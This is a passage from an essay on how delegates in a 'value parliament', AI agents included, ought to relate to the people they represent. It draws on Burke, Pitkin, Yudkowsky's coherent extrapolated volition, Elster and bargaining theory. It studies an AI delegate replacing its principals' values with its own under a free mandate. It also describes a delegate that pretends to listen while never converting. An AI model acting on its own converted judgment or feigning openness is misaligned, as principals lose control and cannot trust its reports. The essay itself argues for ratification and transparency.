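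Burke also granted that if government were only a matter of will, the voters' will should prevail over their representative's. He thought it was a matter of reason and judgment. Someone who accepts his argument but believes that ultimate values are a matter of will could conclude that a delegate should use its own judgment about facts and follow its principals on values. (Burke himself would probably have refused this compromise, since he counted his conscience among the things he would not give up.)

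In *The Concept of Representation*, the political theorist Hanna Pitkin (1967) argues that Burke also believed politicians represent broad, fixed interests, such as trade or agriculture, which exist apart from the people they affect. Birmingham elected no members of Parliament, but in his view Bristol's members represented it anyway, because both cities shared the trading interest. A delegate who represented conservation in this sense would be much like a delegate for a theory, with no supporters to report to and nobody who could release it from its task. But a value parliament gives conservation its seats because a certain number of people support it, so those people have a strong claim to decide how their delegate uses the seats.

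Pitkin also describes several positions between strict instructions and complete independence. For example, a representative might have to consult voters before doing anything new or controversial, or might act on a best guess about their wishes until they send instructions. She rejects the idea that a representative should do what the principal would do. A man who is bad with numbers, for instance, doesn't want the person he sends to a financial conference in his place to panic at the figures as he would.

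According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, Pitkin thought that theorists should not try to reconcile the conflicting demands on a representative. Voters must be able to authorise representatives and hold them to account, while representatives must be able to act independently. Voters' objective interests are supposed to show when either side has gone too far, but an earlier version of the article objects that Pitkin never adequately explains how to identify those interests. This would be especially troublesome in a value parliament, because a delegate who converts from conservation to farming may sincerely think that the conservationists would be better off with its new values, and they would disagree.

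### Five possible mandates

A mandate is the set of instructions or limits under which a delegate acts. Five versions cover most of the range between a messenger and Burke:

- Fixed mandate: the delegate keeps the positions its principal gave it, whatever it hears.
- Facts only: the delegate may correct its beliefs about the world and change its vote accordingly, but it keeps its principal's values.
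- Hypothetical consent: the delegate may also change its values, but only where its principal would make the same change under conditions the principal accepts, such as hearing both sides and taking a week to think.
- Ratification: the delegate may correct facts and propose a change of values, but the new values count only once the principal has approved them.
- Free mandate: the delegate may change its beliefs and values as its own judgment dictates.

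Three cases show the differences. In one, the principals want no animal to suffer needlessly but mistakenly believe that crabs can't feel pain, and their delegate sees good evidence that crabs can. In another, a religious community believes that a river is sacred and regards doubt about this as a failing, and an opponent's argument convinces the community's delegate that it isn't sacred. In the third, a woman hasn't decided between irrigation and the river. She would agree with whichever side she heard first, and her delegate happens to hear the case for irrigation first.

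| Mandate | Pain in crabs | The sacred river | The order of arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mandate | The delegate ignores the evidence | The delegate goes on defending the river | The woman stays undecided |
| Facts only | The delegate votes to protect crabs | The delegate goes on defending the river, unless its sacredness counts as a fact | The woman stays undecided, unless the arguments change her delegate's factual beliefs |
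| Hypothetical consent | The delegate votes to protect crabs | The delegate may change only under the community's own conditions | There is no single answer |
| Ratification | The delegate votes to protect crabs | The community refuses its approval | The woman approves whichever side she hears about first |
| Free mandate | The delegate votes to protect crabs | The delegate stops defending the river | The delegate supports irrigation |

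### Which animals feel pain

Only the fixed mandate gives a bad result for the crabs. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) illustrates the problem with that kind of obedience. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but his helper knows it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instructions but leave him without the diamond. A delegate who represents people who hate animal suffering makes much the same mistake by voting to let people boil crabs alive.

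Yudkowsky's list of ways to help Fred includes letting him look inside the boxes and quietly moving the diamond into box A. Either would get him the diamond, but Fred can check that his helper was right only if he looks. A delegate should therefore tell its principals about every factual correction it acts on, even if it doesn't need their permission.

The harder problem is deciding what counts as factual. In Kira's parliament, 30 of the 100 delegates represent Vertebrate Welfare, the view that the welfare of clams is negligible. Newberry and Ord don't specify whether this is because clams feel almost nothing or because what they feel hardly matters, and most people have probably never had to decide which they mean. If clams' welfare is negligible because they feel almost nothing, evidence that they suffer badly should turn those 30 delegates against the linguine and towards the curry. The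 share of delegates who consider the linguine permissible would fall from 50% to 20%, and the share for the curry would rise from 30% to 60%. If it is negligible because their suffering hardly matters, the same evidence should change nothing.

Uncertainty raises a similar difficulty. Suppose the delegate for people who hate animal suffering learns that there is a 30% chance that crabs feel pain, when its principals had thought there was none. So far, the delegate has changed only a belief. Whether a 30% chance is enough to justify stopping people from boiling crabs is a question about values, and the principals had no reason to consider it while they were sure that crabs feel nothing. Many ordinary words also combine facts and values. Someone who calls a river unhealthy is both describing and judging it.

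Critics of the facts-only rule can object that facts and values can't be cleanly separated. They are right, but the distinction is still useful. A delegate can ask its principals a conditional question, such as what they would want if crabs did feel pain. If their answer is clear, only the factual question remains. If they can't answer, or would need to think about it, the delegate should treat changing its mind as a change of values. This would require many questions, and a delegate determined to have its way could still present a change of values as a factual discovery. Its principals can catch this only if they see what it has changed.

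### A community that regards doubt as a failing

Under the facts-only rule, a delegate may fail the religious community even while keeping its values, because many religious beliefs are partly about facts. The community might believe that a prophet once drank from the river, and old maps might show that the river ran through a different valley in his day. Its members might regard trusting the maps over their tradition as the very failing they want to avoid. The rule doesn't suit people who don't want their mistaken beliefs corrected.

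Yudkowsky's account of Fred suggests a way to tell these cases apart. Suppose Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but would be indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls such wishes muddled, meaning that they contradict each other. The community's wishes are also muddled if its members would later blame their delegate for ignoring the maps. If they would stand by their tradition whatever the maps showed, their wishes are consistent, and a delegate who ignores the maps is giving them what they want.

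Hypothetical consent also depends on conditions that the community accepts. Its members might approve of a change only after their elders had prayed and studied the texts, and a delegate can't replace that with open debate. If a designer insisted on a fair hearing for opponents, that would impose the designer's own idea of good thinking on people who reject it, and the community would no longer accept the conditions.

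Under ratification, the result depends on who counts as the principal. If the elders answer for everyone, a member with private doubts has no say. If all the members answer in confidence, some may approve a change they would never admit to their neighbours. If the community has ten seats and a fifth of its members approve the change, two seats could move while the other eight stay committed to the river. Confidential answers seem better because seats are allotted by counting individuals, but a community that thinks of itself as a single body may see the question itself as an attack.

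A free mandate, which lets delegates change their minds, is the worst rule for a community that refuses to doubt its values. The community would lose its representation as soon as someone persuaded its delegates with a good argument, and would then have good reason to reject the whole parliament. A fixed mandate respects the community's refusal to doubt and protects its seats. This is a smaller concession than it may seem, because other delegates can still outvote the community.

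### The same arguments in a different order

The undecided woman is willing to change her mind, but a fair hearing could lead her to either conclusion, depending on which of the two arguments she hears first. If she hears the case for irrigation first, she supports irrigation and finds the case for the river unconvincing. The reverse happens if she hears the case for the river first.

Under a free mandate, the outcome depends on the order in which the delegate hears the arguments, and so on whoever drew up the agenda. Ratification won't reveal this, because she will sincerely approve of whatever conclusion she reaches and can't know that a different order would have led her to approve of the opposite one just as sincerely.

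Some orders are better than others. People need to know how a dam works before they can judge a claim about what it does, and a conclusion makes little sense before the evidence for it. But neither of the woman's arguments depends on the other, so there is no such reason to put one first.

A delegate with a good model of the woman could test many orders of the arguments and adopt only a conclusion she would reach in nearly all of them. Ten arguments can come in 3,628,800 orders, so the delegate would have to test a sample. This rule prevents accidents of timing from deciding her vote, but it favours her existing view whenever the results are mixed. The delegate could instead divide her vote in proportion to the number of orders that lead to each conclusion, which here gives half to each side. That represents her uncertainty fairly, though she would never vote that way herself.

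A delegate with many principals can use a simpler check for ratification. Suppose it has 40 principals, and 20 hear about irrigation first and the other 20 about the river first. If 16 in each group side with what they heard first, the order mattered more than the arguments, and the delegate has no stable change of mind to report. If 16 in each group side with the river, the delegate has good evidence that its principals find the arguments for the river stronger.

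### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky proposed an ambitious form of hypothetical consent called coherent extrapolated volition. An AI system would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". It would then act where these idealised wishes agree. The system would predict the results of people's reflection, so nobody would have to debate anything. The conditions are supposed to be ones that people accept, since the prediction should draw only on the desires each person would want it to include.

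Yudkowsky classes extrapolations by distance. A short-distance extrapolation is one a person would readily accept, as Fred would agree that he wants box B once somebody explained that the diamond was in it. Now suppose Fred has decided to murder Steve. He tells people that Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred, and he believes hatred never justifies killing. Yudkowsky thinks the murder is not part of what Fred really wants, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it. This extrapolation is medium-distance, which means a person would accept it only after a lot of education and argument. At a long distance, people would find their own idealised wishes incomprehensible.

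When one human acts for another, Yudkowsky allows only a short distance, or little more, between what the person says they want and what the other claims they really want. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his answer is final, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's real wishes while Fred protests. People are too bad at predicting each other, and too fond of running each other's lives, to be allowed more. Yudkowsky thinks that different precautions apply to a very powerful AI system. But a delegate in a parliament is in much the same position as the politician, so the limit should apply to AI delegates too, at least until someone has shown that they can reliably predict people's considered views.

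A larger objection is that there may be no single answer to what a person would want. Fred comes from fictional islands where nobody has heard of AI. After years of study he might be able to design an AI system, but Yudkowsky accepts that Fred could develop in different ways and design different systems. Yudkowsky calls this unpredictability spread. Where spread is large, he thinks the system should leave people's options open rather than guess, and if the confusion is too great it should call a programmer or shut down safely. He also suggested that preventing something should take less agreement than making it happen. Soon afterwards he decided that the starting procedure need not include this rule, because it might make the procedure too hard to improve.

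The answer might also depend on how the programmers first define an idealised wish. Different definitions could lead to different final results, each best by its own standard. Yudkowsky accepts this as long as the result is a good place to live. That may be reasonable when choosing among several very good outcomes, but it won't reassure delegates dividing a reserve. One result might be farmland and another wilderness, and the people who reached each might regard the other as a terrible mistake.

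Somebody also has to choose the company in which people grow up "farther together". Yudkowsky says the system should not imagine people making all their decisions alone in a padded cell. But in the Colorado experiment, liberals and conservatives moved further apart after talking only to people from their own city. A farmer who "grows up" among farmers may come to want something quite different from what the same farmer would want in mixed company.

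People may accept the procedure only because they expect it to prove them right. Yudkowsky imagines unusually cautious programmers in al-Qaeda who fear that their own errors could ruin the future of Islam. They agree to include all of humanity in the extrapolation because they expect that everyone who knew enough would become a Muslim. Yudkowsky would accept the same procedure while expecting a very different result. Such agreement could prevent a fight over who controls the system, but it might not last once the result is announced.

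As a safeguard, Yudkowsky considers appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only ratify or reject it on everyone's behalf. He worries that this check might let an earlier generation veto the future, since an American from 1800 would have found much about the year 2000 horrifying, including changes that most people now consider moral progress. Ordinary ratification has the same weakness, because a principal who sees only the end of a long chain of arguments may reject a conclusion she would have accepted one step at a time. Her delegate can partly avoid this by submitting the steps separately, so she can stop wherever she disagrees.

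### When half the conservation delegates convert

In the reserve example, the farming delegates have 60 seats, the conservation delegates have 40, and the bargaining solution is to farm 60% of the land. If a farming delegate's speech converts 20 conservation delegates to the farmers' values, the balance becomes 80 to 20 and the farmed share *x* rises from 0.6 to 0.8. The conservationists whom the delegates represent lose half of their land, although none of them heard the speech or changed their mind.

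The speech can help the farmers without fully converting anyone. Suppose the 20 delegates come to think that farmland and habitat are equally valuable. Each then values the outcome at 0.5*x* + 0.5(1 − *x*), which is 0.5 whatever *x* is. Their gain is constant, so it doesn't affect which division has the highest product. That leaves weights of 60 and 20, so *x* is 60/80, or 0.75. Making 20 opponents neutral gives the farmers three quarters of what they would have gained by converting them.

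For the same reason, it isn't enough for converted delegates to abstain. If all 20 abstained, the weights would again be 60 and 20, and the farmed share would again be 0.75. Someone has to take over their seats. A human delegate could resign in favour of a substitute, and an AI delegate could start again from its original instructions. Conversions do some harm even when they cancel out. If 20 delegates converted in each direction, *x* would stay at 0.6, but 40 delegates would be negotiating the details for people they no longer agree with.

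When a delegate changes its mind, its seats could follow the delegate or its principals. The case for following the delegate is that debate is a waste of time if it can't affect the vote, as Burke might have argued. The delegate's conversion may also be a sign that the argument was good and that its principals would have accepted it if they had been there.

If so, the delegates can put the argument to their principals. Suppose it convinces half of the people whose delegates converted. The balance is then 70 to 30, so the farmed share is 0.7. If the parliament had followed the delegates, it would have farmed another tenth of the reserve because of an argument that had failed to convince the people who lost by it. The seats should therefore reflect the principals' views, and delegates who are converted should take that as a reason to consult their principals. If a decision can't wait for this,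 the parliament can use the principals' last known views and, where possible, choose something that it can reverse later. Factual updates don't raise this problem. A conservation delegate who learns that a new way of farming spares the wildlife can vote for it at once, because the delegate is still pursuing what the conservationists want.

*Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* asks what can make representation legitimate if politicians help to shape their voters' preferences. This question complicates ratification, because a converted delegate is newly enthusiastic about one side and decides which arguments to pass on to its principals, so it is no longer a neutral messenger. The principals should at least hear from another of their delegates who heard the same speech and was not convinced.

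### Whether AI agents are fit partners

A free mandate assumes that a delegate is a suitable participant in the debate as well as a capable one. In the workshop draft *Talk to a Human . . .Speak to a Human*, Pressly (2026) argues that AI agents can't be full partners in democratic deliberation. He accepts that a chatbot that is patient, well informed and good at understanding people who express themselves badly might exchange reasons better than most humans do, but he argues that it would still lack a citizen's standing.

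Citizens who argue about a law will all have to live under it. They can hold each other to account, and each can recognise that they might have been in the other's position. None of this is true of the chatbot. Its user can close it whenever the conversation becomes unpleasant, and it has no comparable power over the user. Its owner can alter or delete it, but nobody can punish it. The chatbot and its user also do not share a world as neighbours do, who must keep living near each other after an argument.

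Pressly is mainly concerned with citizens deliberating as citizens, and a representative may not need the same standing. A lawyer can argue a case without facing the client's sentence. An AI delegate that has a fixed mandate or seeks ratification is in a similar position, because the people who will live with the decision still make up their own minds. Under a free mandate, the delegate's conclusions replace theirs, and Pressly's argument applies much more strongly. Burke claimed the right to use his own judgment as someone who would have to answer for abusing it. Principals can replace an AI delegate that abuses its freedom, but the delegate has nothing to lose.

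A good factual argument is good whoever it convinces, since anybody can check the records of when fish spawn. This is less clear for arguments about values. A delegate's conversion shows what its principals would think only if the same arguments would persuade them, and what persuades an AI agent depends on how its developer trained it. Unless they are checked against the conservationists' own reactions, the 20 conversions over the reserve might reflect the developer's training more than what the conservationists would think.

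Pressly also worries that people who argue with AI agents instead of each other may start to find their neighbours slow and unreasonable by comparison, and lose the habit of tolerating them. He concedes that the damage probably won't be catastrophic, and some of his evidence is indirect. For example, he cites Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), who found that students who wrote essays with a language model became less inclined to evaluate its output critically, but essay writing is only loosely comparable to political argument. Still, a conservationist whose delegate does all the arguing may never have to listen to a farmer. Ratification would at least require her to consider the farmers' arguments, though she could do that without meeting any of them.

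## Why delegates may argue insincerely or refuse to listen

A mandate sets when a delegate may change its mind, but the delegate still decides how honestly to argue and how carefully to listen. It may get more for its principals by exaggerating than by telling the truth, and it may lose less if it ignores all arguments than if it considers them.

### Interests presented as principles

Elster studied how delegates talked in two assemblies that wrote constitutions. The Federal Convention met behind closed doors in Philadelphia in 1787. The French Assemblée Constituante sat from 1789 to 1791 in front of noisy spectators. In *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation* (2005), a French translation of a 1995 essay, Elster asks why delegates who cared only about their own side would argue instead of making an offer or demanding a vote.

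Groups rarely defend a proposal in public by saying that they would benefit from it. Elster (1995) observes in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* that large parties argue that majority voting gives the country stable governments, while small parties argue that proportional voting represents more people. At the Philadelphia convention, the small states wanted the same number of votes as the large ones in the upper house of the new legislature, and the large states wanted votes in proportion to population. Both sides appealed to equality, but the small states meant equality between states and the large states meant equality between voters.

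Elster gives several reasons why self-interested delegates might argue in impartial terms. A delegate who seems to act on principle also seems ready to take a loss rather than compromise, so opponents may give in. This helps weak delegates most, since strong ones can rely on their strength. Delegates with no stake in the question may respond to an impartial reason even if they know why the speaker is offering it. Impartial language also hides private deals from the public, helps a beaten opponent save face, and avoids the disapproval that open selfishness attracts.

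Elster points out that hypocrisy would not work if everyone were a hypocrite, because if the public interest moved nobody, "nobody would have anything to gain by appealing to it". He also gives examples of delegates who acted against their own interests. After communism fell in Czechoslovakia, Václav Havel's group, Civil Forum, wrote the rules for the first election. Majority voting would have let it win nearly all the seats, but it chose a proportional system because it wanted every political tendency in parliament, including the Communists. Some people who argue for their own interests also believe what they say. Alexis de Tocqueville, who helped to draft the French constitution of 1848, thought political parties were good at forming short-lived convictions that suited the needs of the moment.

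### Threats presented as warnings

On 30 June 1787, at the height of the dispute over the upper house, David Brearly of New Jersey moved that the Convention write to New Hampshire and urge its absent deputies to attend. He said the subject was so difficult, and opinion so divided, that the delegates needed all the help they could get. Madison adds in his notes of the debate, *Saturday, June 30*, that everyone understood the real purpose. New Hampshire, like New Jersey, was a small state and would presumably vote against representation by population.

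Gunning Bedford of Delaware then went much further, saying that the large states dared not dissolve the confederation because the small ones would find "some foreign ally of more honor and good faith." He added that he didn't mean to intimidate anyone, and that this was just a natural consequence the Convention ought to avoid.

Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania, a large state, answered on 5 July. He asked what would happen if the large states agreed on a plan and the small ones refused it. He said the country had to be united: "If persuasion does not unite it, the sword will." He predicted that the stronger party would then treat the weaker as traitors, and that the gallows would finish the sword's work. He also said that somebody seemed to have threatened to invite foreign powers.

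Both sides then backed down, or at least changed their wording. Hugh Williamson said Morris had only been describing the likely results of anarchy, not calling for anyone to draw a sword against the small states. Bedford said he had meant that if the large states broke up the union, foreign powers with designs on the country would see an advantage in befriending the small states, not that the small states would ask for foreign help. The small states eventually got their equal vote.

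Elster defines a threat as a statement about what the speaker will do, and a warning as a statement about what will happen whatever the speaker does. Speakers have good reason to prefer warnings. A threat has already failed by the time the speaker has to carry it out, and doing so usually leaves the speaker worse off, so opponents may not believe it. A warning only has to be true, since it doesn't depend on the speaker acting. When a union leader says that he won't be able to stop his members from striking, the employer may suspect that he could, but the leader probably does know his members better. He may even have stirred them up beforehand to make the warning true.

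French delegates used the same device in July 1789, when the king moved troops close to the assembly at Versailles. The Comte de Mirabeau warned him that the soldiers might forget their contract and remember that they were men. Saying this in public made a mutiny more likely, so the remark fell somewhere between a warning and a threat. Within days a crowd had stormed the Bastille and the king had agreed to withdraw the troops.

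Elster sees no reason to expect fairer decisions when speakers replace threats with warnings. The change helps whichever side has a plausible warning. A union can blame its angry members, but managers who plan a lockout can hardly claim that it is beyond their control.

### The civilizing force of hypocrisy

Elster is more hopeful about interests that speakers present as principles, because speakers have to ask for less if they want to be believed. Suppose rich people want a tax cut for the rich alone, and argue that it will eventually benefit everybody. The argument fits their interest so neatly that nobody will believe it. They would do better to propose a cut for some of the rich and some of the poor. They then get less than they wanted, and some poorer people get a cut they lacked the power to demand. Elster calls this the civilizing force of hypocrisy, and expects it to make decisions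 fairer on average than open bargaining would.

It can also help people who have no seat. At Philadelphia, Elbridge Gerry proposed limiting the number of new western states so they could never outvote the Atlantic ones. George Mason argued that any new states must have equal treatment, since the delegates should not give up what they knew to be right just because it might favour states that did not exist yet. Elster reports that arguments of this kind prevailed. The bargaining formula would have given the future westerners nothing, because it counts only the gains of those at the table, and they had nobody there to bargain for them.

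Another of Elster's examples is much less reassuring. In the 1920s Yale University wanted fewer Jewish students but did not want to announce a quota, so it adopted a policy of geographical diversity. Most Jewish applicants came from around New York, so the policy reduced their numbers without mentioning religion. The pretext softened the discrimination slightly, since a Jewish applicant from Milwaukee might benefit, but it also made the policy much harder to attack. American states similarly used literacy tests to keep black people and Catholics from voting. Elster admits that his claim about fairness is speculative, and it depends on an audience that can recognise a pretext.

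Arguing from principle can also make it hard for a speaker to compromise. In August 1789 three radical deputies offered the moderate leader Jean-Joseph Mounier a deal. They would support an absolute royal veto and a second chamber if he agreed, among other things, to end the king's power to dissolve the assembly. Mounier replied that he could not make concessions on a matter of principle, though historians suspect that he also expected to win. Two weeks later the assembly rejected both the second chamber and the absolute veto.

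### When arguments move negotiators

Delegates may not keep arguments about facts and principles separate from bargaining over interests, so an observer may be unable to tell from their speech which they are doing. Katharina Holzinger (2004), in *Bargaining Through Arguing*, classified what participants said during a German mediation over waste management and found that the two modes nearly always appeared together. People with conflicting interests gave reasons for their demands, disputed one another's facts, and made offers during those disputes.

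The argumentation theorists van Laar and Krabbe hold that even an offer made without stated reasons implies an argument. In their example, a salesman asks 7,000 euros for a piano and a customer offers 6,000. The salesman comes down to 6,500, and the customer accepts on condition that he gets the piano up to her apartment. Each offer implies a claim that the deal is worth it to the other person, and each refusal disputes the latest claim. By the end, both know more about what the other wants. This reading applies only if the parties are trying to convince each other on reasonable grounds, and it gets weaker the more they rely on tricks or pressure.

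The presence of arguments in a debate doesn't show that they had any effect. *Arguing and Persuasion in the European Convention* (Kleine and Risse, 2005) examines when arguments do have an effect, using the assembly of just over a hundred members that drafted a constitutional treaty for the European Union in 2002 and 2003. Earlier conferences of governments had repeatedly postponed the hardest questions. The Convention produced a single text and postponed nothing, although governments later reopened some of the institutional questions.

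Kleine and Risse propose that persuasion requires a listener who is somewhat uncertain. She is then more likely to accept an argument that fits principles she already holds and comes from a speaker she considers honest, expert or entitled to speak for the public. Most members of the Convention were parliamentarians who could make up their own minds, whereas governments send negotiators with binding instructions. Members sat in alphabetical order, which kept parties and countries from forming blocs in the room. The order of business may also matter. The Convention spent its first months only listening, before working groups studied particular questions and members proposed amendments.

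These are hypotheses, and the Convention's success may have other explanations. Paul Magnette and Kalypso Nicolaïdis thought that deliberation had worked only on marginal questions, such as how to simplify the treaties, and that ordinary bargaining had decided the important ones. Kleine and Risse reply that researchers often call a question important only after seeing how hard people fought over it. They suggest better signs of real persuasion, including that the result surprises observers and that participants all give the same reasons for it. Shared reasons are weaker evidence than they seem, because Elster's hypocrites would also learn to give the same reasons.

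### Talk that costs nothing

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied messages that are free to send and that the listener can't check, which economists now call cheap talk. They showed that these messages become less informative as the speaker's and listener's interests diverge.

To apply their result to the dam, suppose the fish need the gates open for somewhere between 0 and 12 weeks, every length is equally likely, and only the river delegate knows the answer. The farm delegate has enough votes to decide how long the gates stay open. It wants to open them for exactly as long as the fish need, while the river delegate always wants one week more. Each delegate wants the opening to be as close as possible to its own ideal.

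The farm delegate can't trust precise figures from the river delegate, which would add a week to each one if it expected to be believed. But the farm delegate can trust a rough answer. Suppose the river delegate says only whether the fish need less or more than four weeks. The farm delegate then opens the gates for the middle of the range, which is two weeks in the first case and eight in the second. If the fish need exactly four weeks, the river delegate wants five, which is equally far from two and eight. If they need less, it prefers two weeks, and if they need more, it prefers eight, so it has no reason to lie.

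| Extra weeks the river delegate wants | The most it can credibly report |
|---|---|
| None | The exact number of weeks |
| Half a week | Under 2 weeks, 2 to 6 weeks, or over 6 weeks |
| 1 week | Under or over 4 weeks |
| 2 weeks | Under or over 2 weeks |
| 3 weeks or more | Nothing |

Both delegates do worse as a result. On average, even the river delegate would do better if it could commit to telling the truth, because it would then miss its ideal by only one week each time. Without that commitment, the farm delegate may open the gates for eight weeks when the fish need five.

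The result applies to claims that a listener must take on trust, such as "my principals would never accept that" or "this matters enormously to us". It doesn't apply to spawning records that anyone can inspect. It also doesn't quite apply to moral arguments, because a listener can judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises without trusting the speaker.

### Unanimity and honest debate

*Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen, 2006) shows that requiring everyone's consent can make honest debate harder, even though speakers then have to convince every listener. In the paper's model, committee members each have some private information, discuss it and then vote. Under unanimity, they can all be fully honest only if everyone knows that they all want the same thing in every circumstance. Whenever full honesty is possible under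 unanimity, it is also possible under any other voting rule. If members are unsure of one another's preferences, majority rule can sometimes support full honesty where unanimity can't.

A veto makes it safe for a delegate to exaggerate. Suppose the gates will open only if every delegate agrees, and the anglers' delegate has a private survey with disappointing results but considers reporting good ones. The lie matters only if it wins over a delegate who would otherwise have refused. If the anglers' delegate then hears everyone else's evidence and decides the gates should stay shut, it can still vote no, so lying can't hurt it and may help. Under majority rule it has no veto, and its lie might persuade the others to open the gates when it would rather keep them shut. That risk may keep it honest if it doesn't know what the others want.

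People in experiments are more truthful than this suggests. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv (2011) let groups talk freely before voting under simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity. Most participants revealed what they knew, and the voting rule made much less difference than when nobody could talk. A professional delegate might still exploit an advantage that laboratory volunteers ignore.

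Vetoes also protect minorities in bargaining, since a side can refuse any deal that would leave it worse off than no deal. A parliament may therefore have to give up some honesty to get that protection. The European Convention avoided this choice by deciding by consensus without defining the word, so no member could be sure of having a veto. Kleine and Risse note that this made threats to block everything much less effective.

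### The advantage of a closed delegate

A delegate can be truthful and still refuse to listen. In the reserve example, farming has 60 seats and conservation has 40, and the farmed share *x* equals farming's share of the seats. Suppose each side decides in advance whether its delegates will be open or closed to arguments about values. Closed delegates never convert, but an open delegate who hears the other side has a one in four chance of converting, which moves its seat to that side.

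If only conservation is open, an average of 10 of its 40 delegates convert, and farming ends up with 70 seats. If only farming is open, 15 of its 60 convert and it ends up with 45. If both are open, farming loses 15 and gains 10, which leaves it with 55.

| Expected farmed share *x* | Conservation closed | Conservation open |
|---|---|---|
| Farming closed | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Farming open | 0.45 | 0.55 |

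The farmers' original values favor a higher *x*. The farmers gain 0.15 by those values if their delegates refuse to listen, whatever the conservation delegates do. The conservation side wants a lower *x* and gains 0.10 if its delegates refuse to listen, whatever the farmers' delegates do. If both sides act on this reasoning, neither listens.

The farmers prefer 0.60 to 0.55, so they would refuse even a reliable agreement that both sides be open. If everyone is equally persuadable, the larger side has more delegates to lose. The farmers would stay at 0.60 only if conservation delegates converted with probability three eighths while their own still converted with probability one quarter. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides do better if both cooperate than if both act selfishly.

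Thomas Schelling explained the advantage of stubbornness in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A bargainer who can't make a concession may force the other side to make one, and one way to become such a bargainer is to send an agent with orders the agent can't change. Schelling noted that a firm may hire a collection agency partly because the agency won't listen to debtors' pleas. Later work on strategic delegation examines what kind of representative a person should choose, given that the choice changes how others behave. The best choice is often someone whose preferences differ from one's own. Bård Harstad (2010), in *Strategic Delegation and Voting Rules*, found that it depends on the size of the majority required. When a project needs nearly everyone's consent, a reluctant delegate is the better choice, because the others must offer more to win them over. When a small majority is enough,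 the others may leave a reluctant delegate out of the winning coalition, so an enthusiast is the better choice.

Schelling's agent helps only if the other side knows that the agent can't give way, but a delegate who refuses to be converted keeps its seats even if nobody knows about the refusal. Such a delegate can therefore pretend to listen, nodding, asking thoughtful questions and praising good points to encourage the other side to keep an open mind.

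### Why facts are different

The table includes only conversions from one set of values to another, and when delegates are dividing a fixed amount of land, one side's gain is the other's loss. But a factual correction can increase the total, as it did when the conservation delegates learned that the new farming method would spare the wildlife. If they had refused to consider the evidence, their own principals would have got half as much.

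A delegate can also lose by staying open to evidence. If it learns correctly that its principals' fallback is worse than they thought, it will settle for less, and false information can leave it even worse off. A delegate therefore does best to be open to claims it can check and suspicious of the rest. It may also reject a true claim because it suspects that an opponent is presenting a value judgment as a fact.

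Speakers are under some pressure to produce evidence that listeners can check. Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considered a seller who can keep quiet about a product's quality but can't lie about it. Sensible buyers treat silence as a bad sign, so the seller discloses nearly everything. Delegates in a parliament could be equally suspicious of anyone who makes a claim about fish but won't release the survey, as long as they know the survey exists.

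### Remedies and their limits

If each side chooses its own mandate, each has a reason to choose a closed one, so the parliament would have to set a common rule. A rule that all delegates must consider factual evidence should be fairly easy to agree on, since it can benefit everyone. The farmers would oppose a rule that all delegates must be open to persuasion about values, because they would expect to lose 0.05. They might have accepted it before the seats were counted, when they didn't know which side would be larger. Enforcing this rule is even harder than agreeing on it, because the parliament can require a delegate to answer an argument, and even to restate it in terms the other side accepts, but can't require the delegate to find it convincing.

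Tying seats to principals reduces what a side can lose. Suppose a converted delegate's seat moves only if its principals approve, and they approve half the time. The expected *x* is then 0.65 if only conservation is open, 0.525 if only farming is, and 0.575 if both are. Each side still gains by being closed, but half as much as before. A delegate can also protect its seats by not telling its principals about good arguments, unless the parliament sends the arguments to them directly. The principals may refuse to listen too, but they have a reason to listen that the table leaves out. The table's results are all measured by the values people started with, but a woman who thinks she might be wrong about the river may want to find out, even if she ends up on the other side.

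Public and secret debates each have advantages and drawbacks. Philadelphia's delegates kept their debates secret because they knew that vanity would stop them from abandoning a position they had taken in public. James Madison later said that in secret each man stayed "open to the force of argument". But secrecy also made bargaining less embarrassing. Southern delegates hardly tried to defend slavery as right, and mostly threatened to leave the union or warned that their states might reject the constitution. In France, where the public was watching, every speaker appealed to the public interest. Radicals insisted on voting by roll call and circulated their opponents' names in Paris, and some deputies voted against their convictions because they feared for their lives.

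Elster concludes that arguing in private is best and bargaining in public is worst. But privacy encourages bargaining and publicity encourages argument, so the choice is usually between private bargains and public speeches, and he doesn't claim that either is better in general. Comparing two assemblies can't prove much, since the French one had about 1,200 members to Philadelphia's 55 and met during a revolution. Jeffrey Checkel, a political scientist, thinks that an audience produces ritual speeches and that persuasion happens behind closed doors. Kleine and Risse suggest that the effect depends on the audience, and that public argument should work best when delegates have not settled their preferences and need the consent of the people watching.

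Elster recommends private committees and public plenary sessions, and thinks the makers of Spain's 1978 constitution may have come closest to the right balance between the two. He would also keep the assembly away from large cities and troops, and give it a deadline so that nobody gains by stalling. Elster (2008), in *The Optimal Design of a Constitution-making Process*, adds that an assembly should be large enough to prevent bargaining but small enough for a real exchange of views. The French deputies barred themselves from the next legislature so that they could not write comfortable jobs for themselves into the constitution.

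Private committees are harder to justify in a value parliament, because principals who can't see the debate can't tell whether their delegate was persuaded, tricked or bribed. The parliament could keep a full record and release it after the vote. Delegates could then change their minds during the session without an audience, but would still have to explain themselves afterwards. However, delegates who know the record will be released may still tailor their speeches to the people who will read it.

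## Where persuasion becomes manipulation

A delegate that tailors a speech to its readers may only be making a good argument easier to follow, or it may be using what it knows about them to win agreement that the argument doesn't justify. A parliament would presumably want to allow clear explanation and forbid manipulation, but philosophers disagree about how to tell them apart.

Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, begins by observing that manipulation gets people to do something they weren't initially inclined to do. Sound arguments and threats do this too, so a definition of manipulation has to explain how it differs from both. An argument offers reasons that the listener can examine for herself, while a threat openly makes one of her options worse but still leaves her to decide whether to give in.

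### Four definitions

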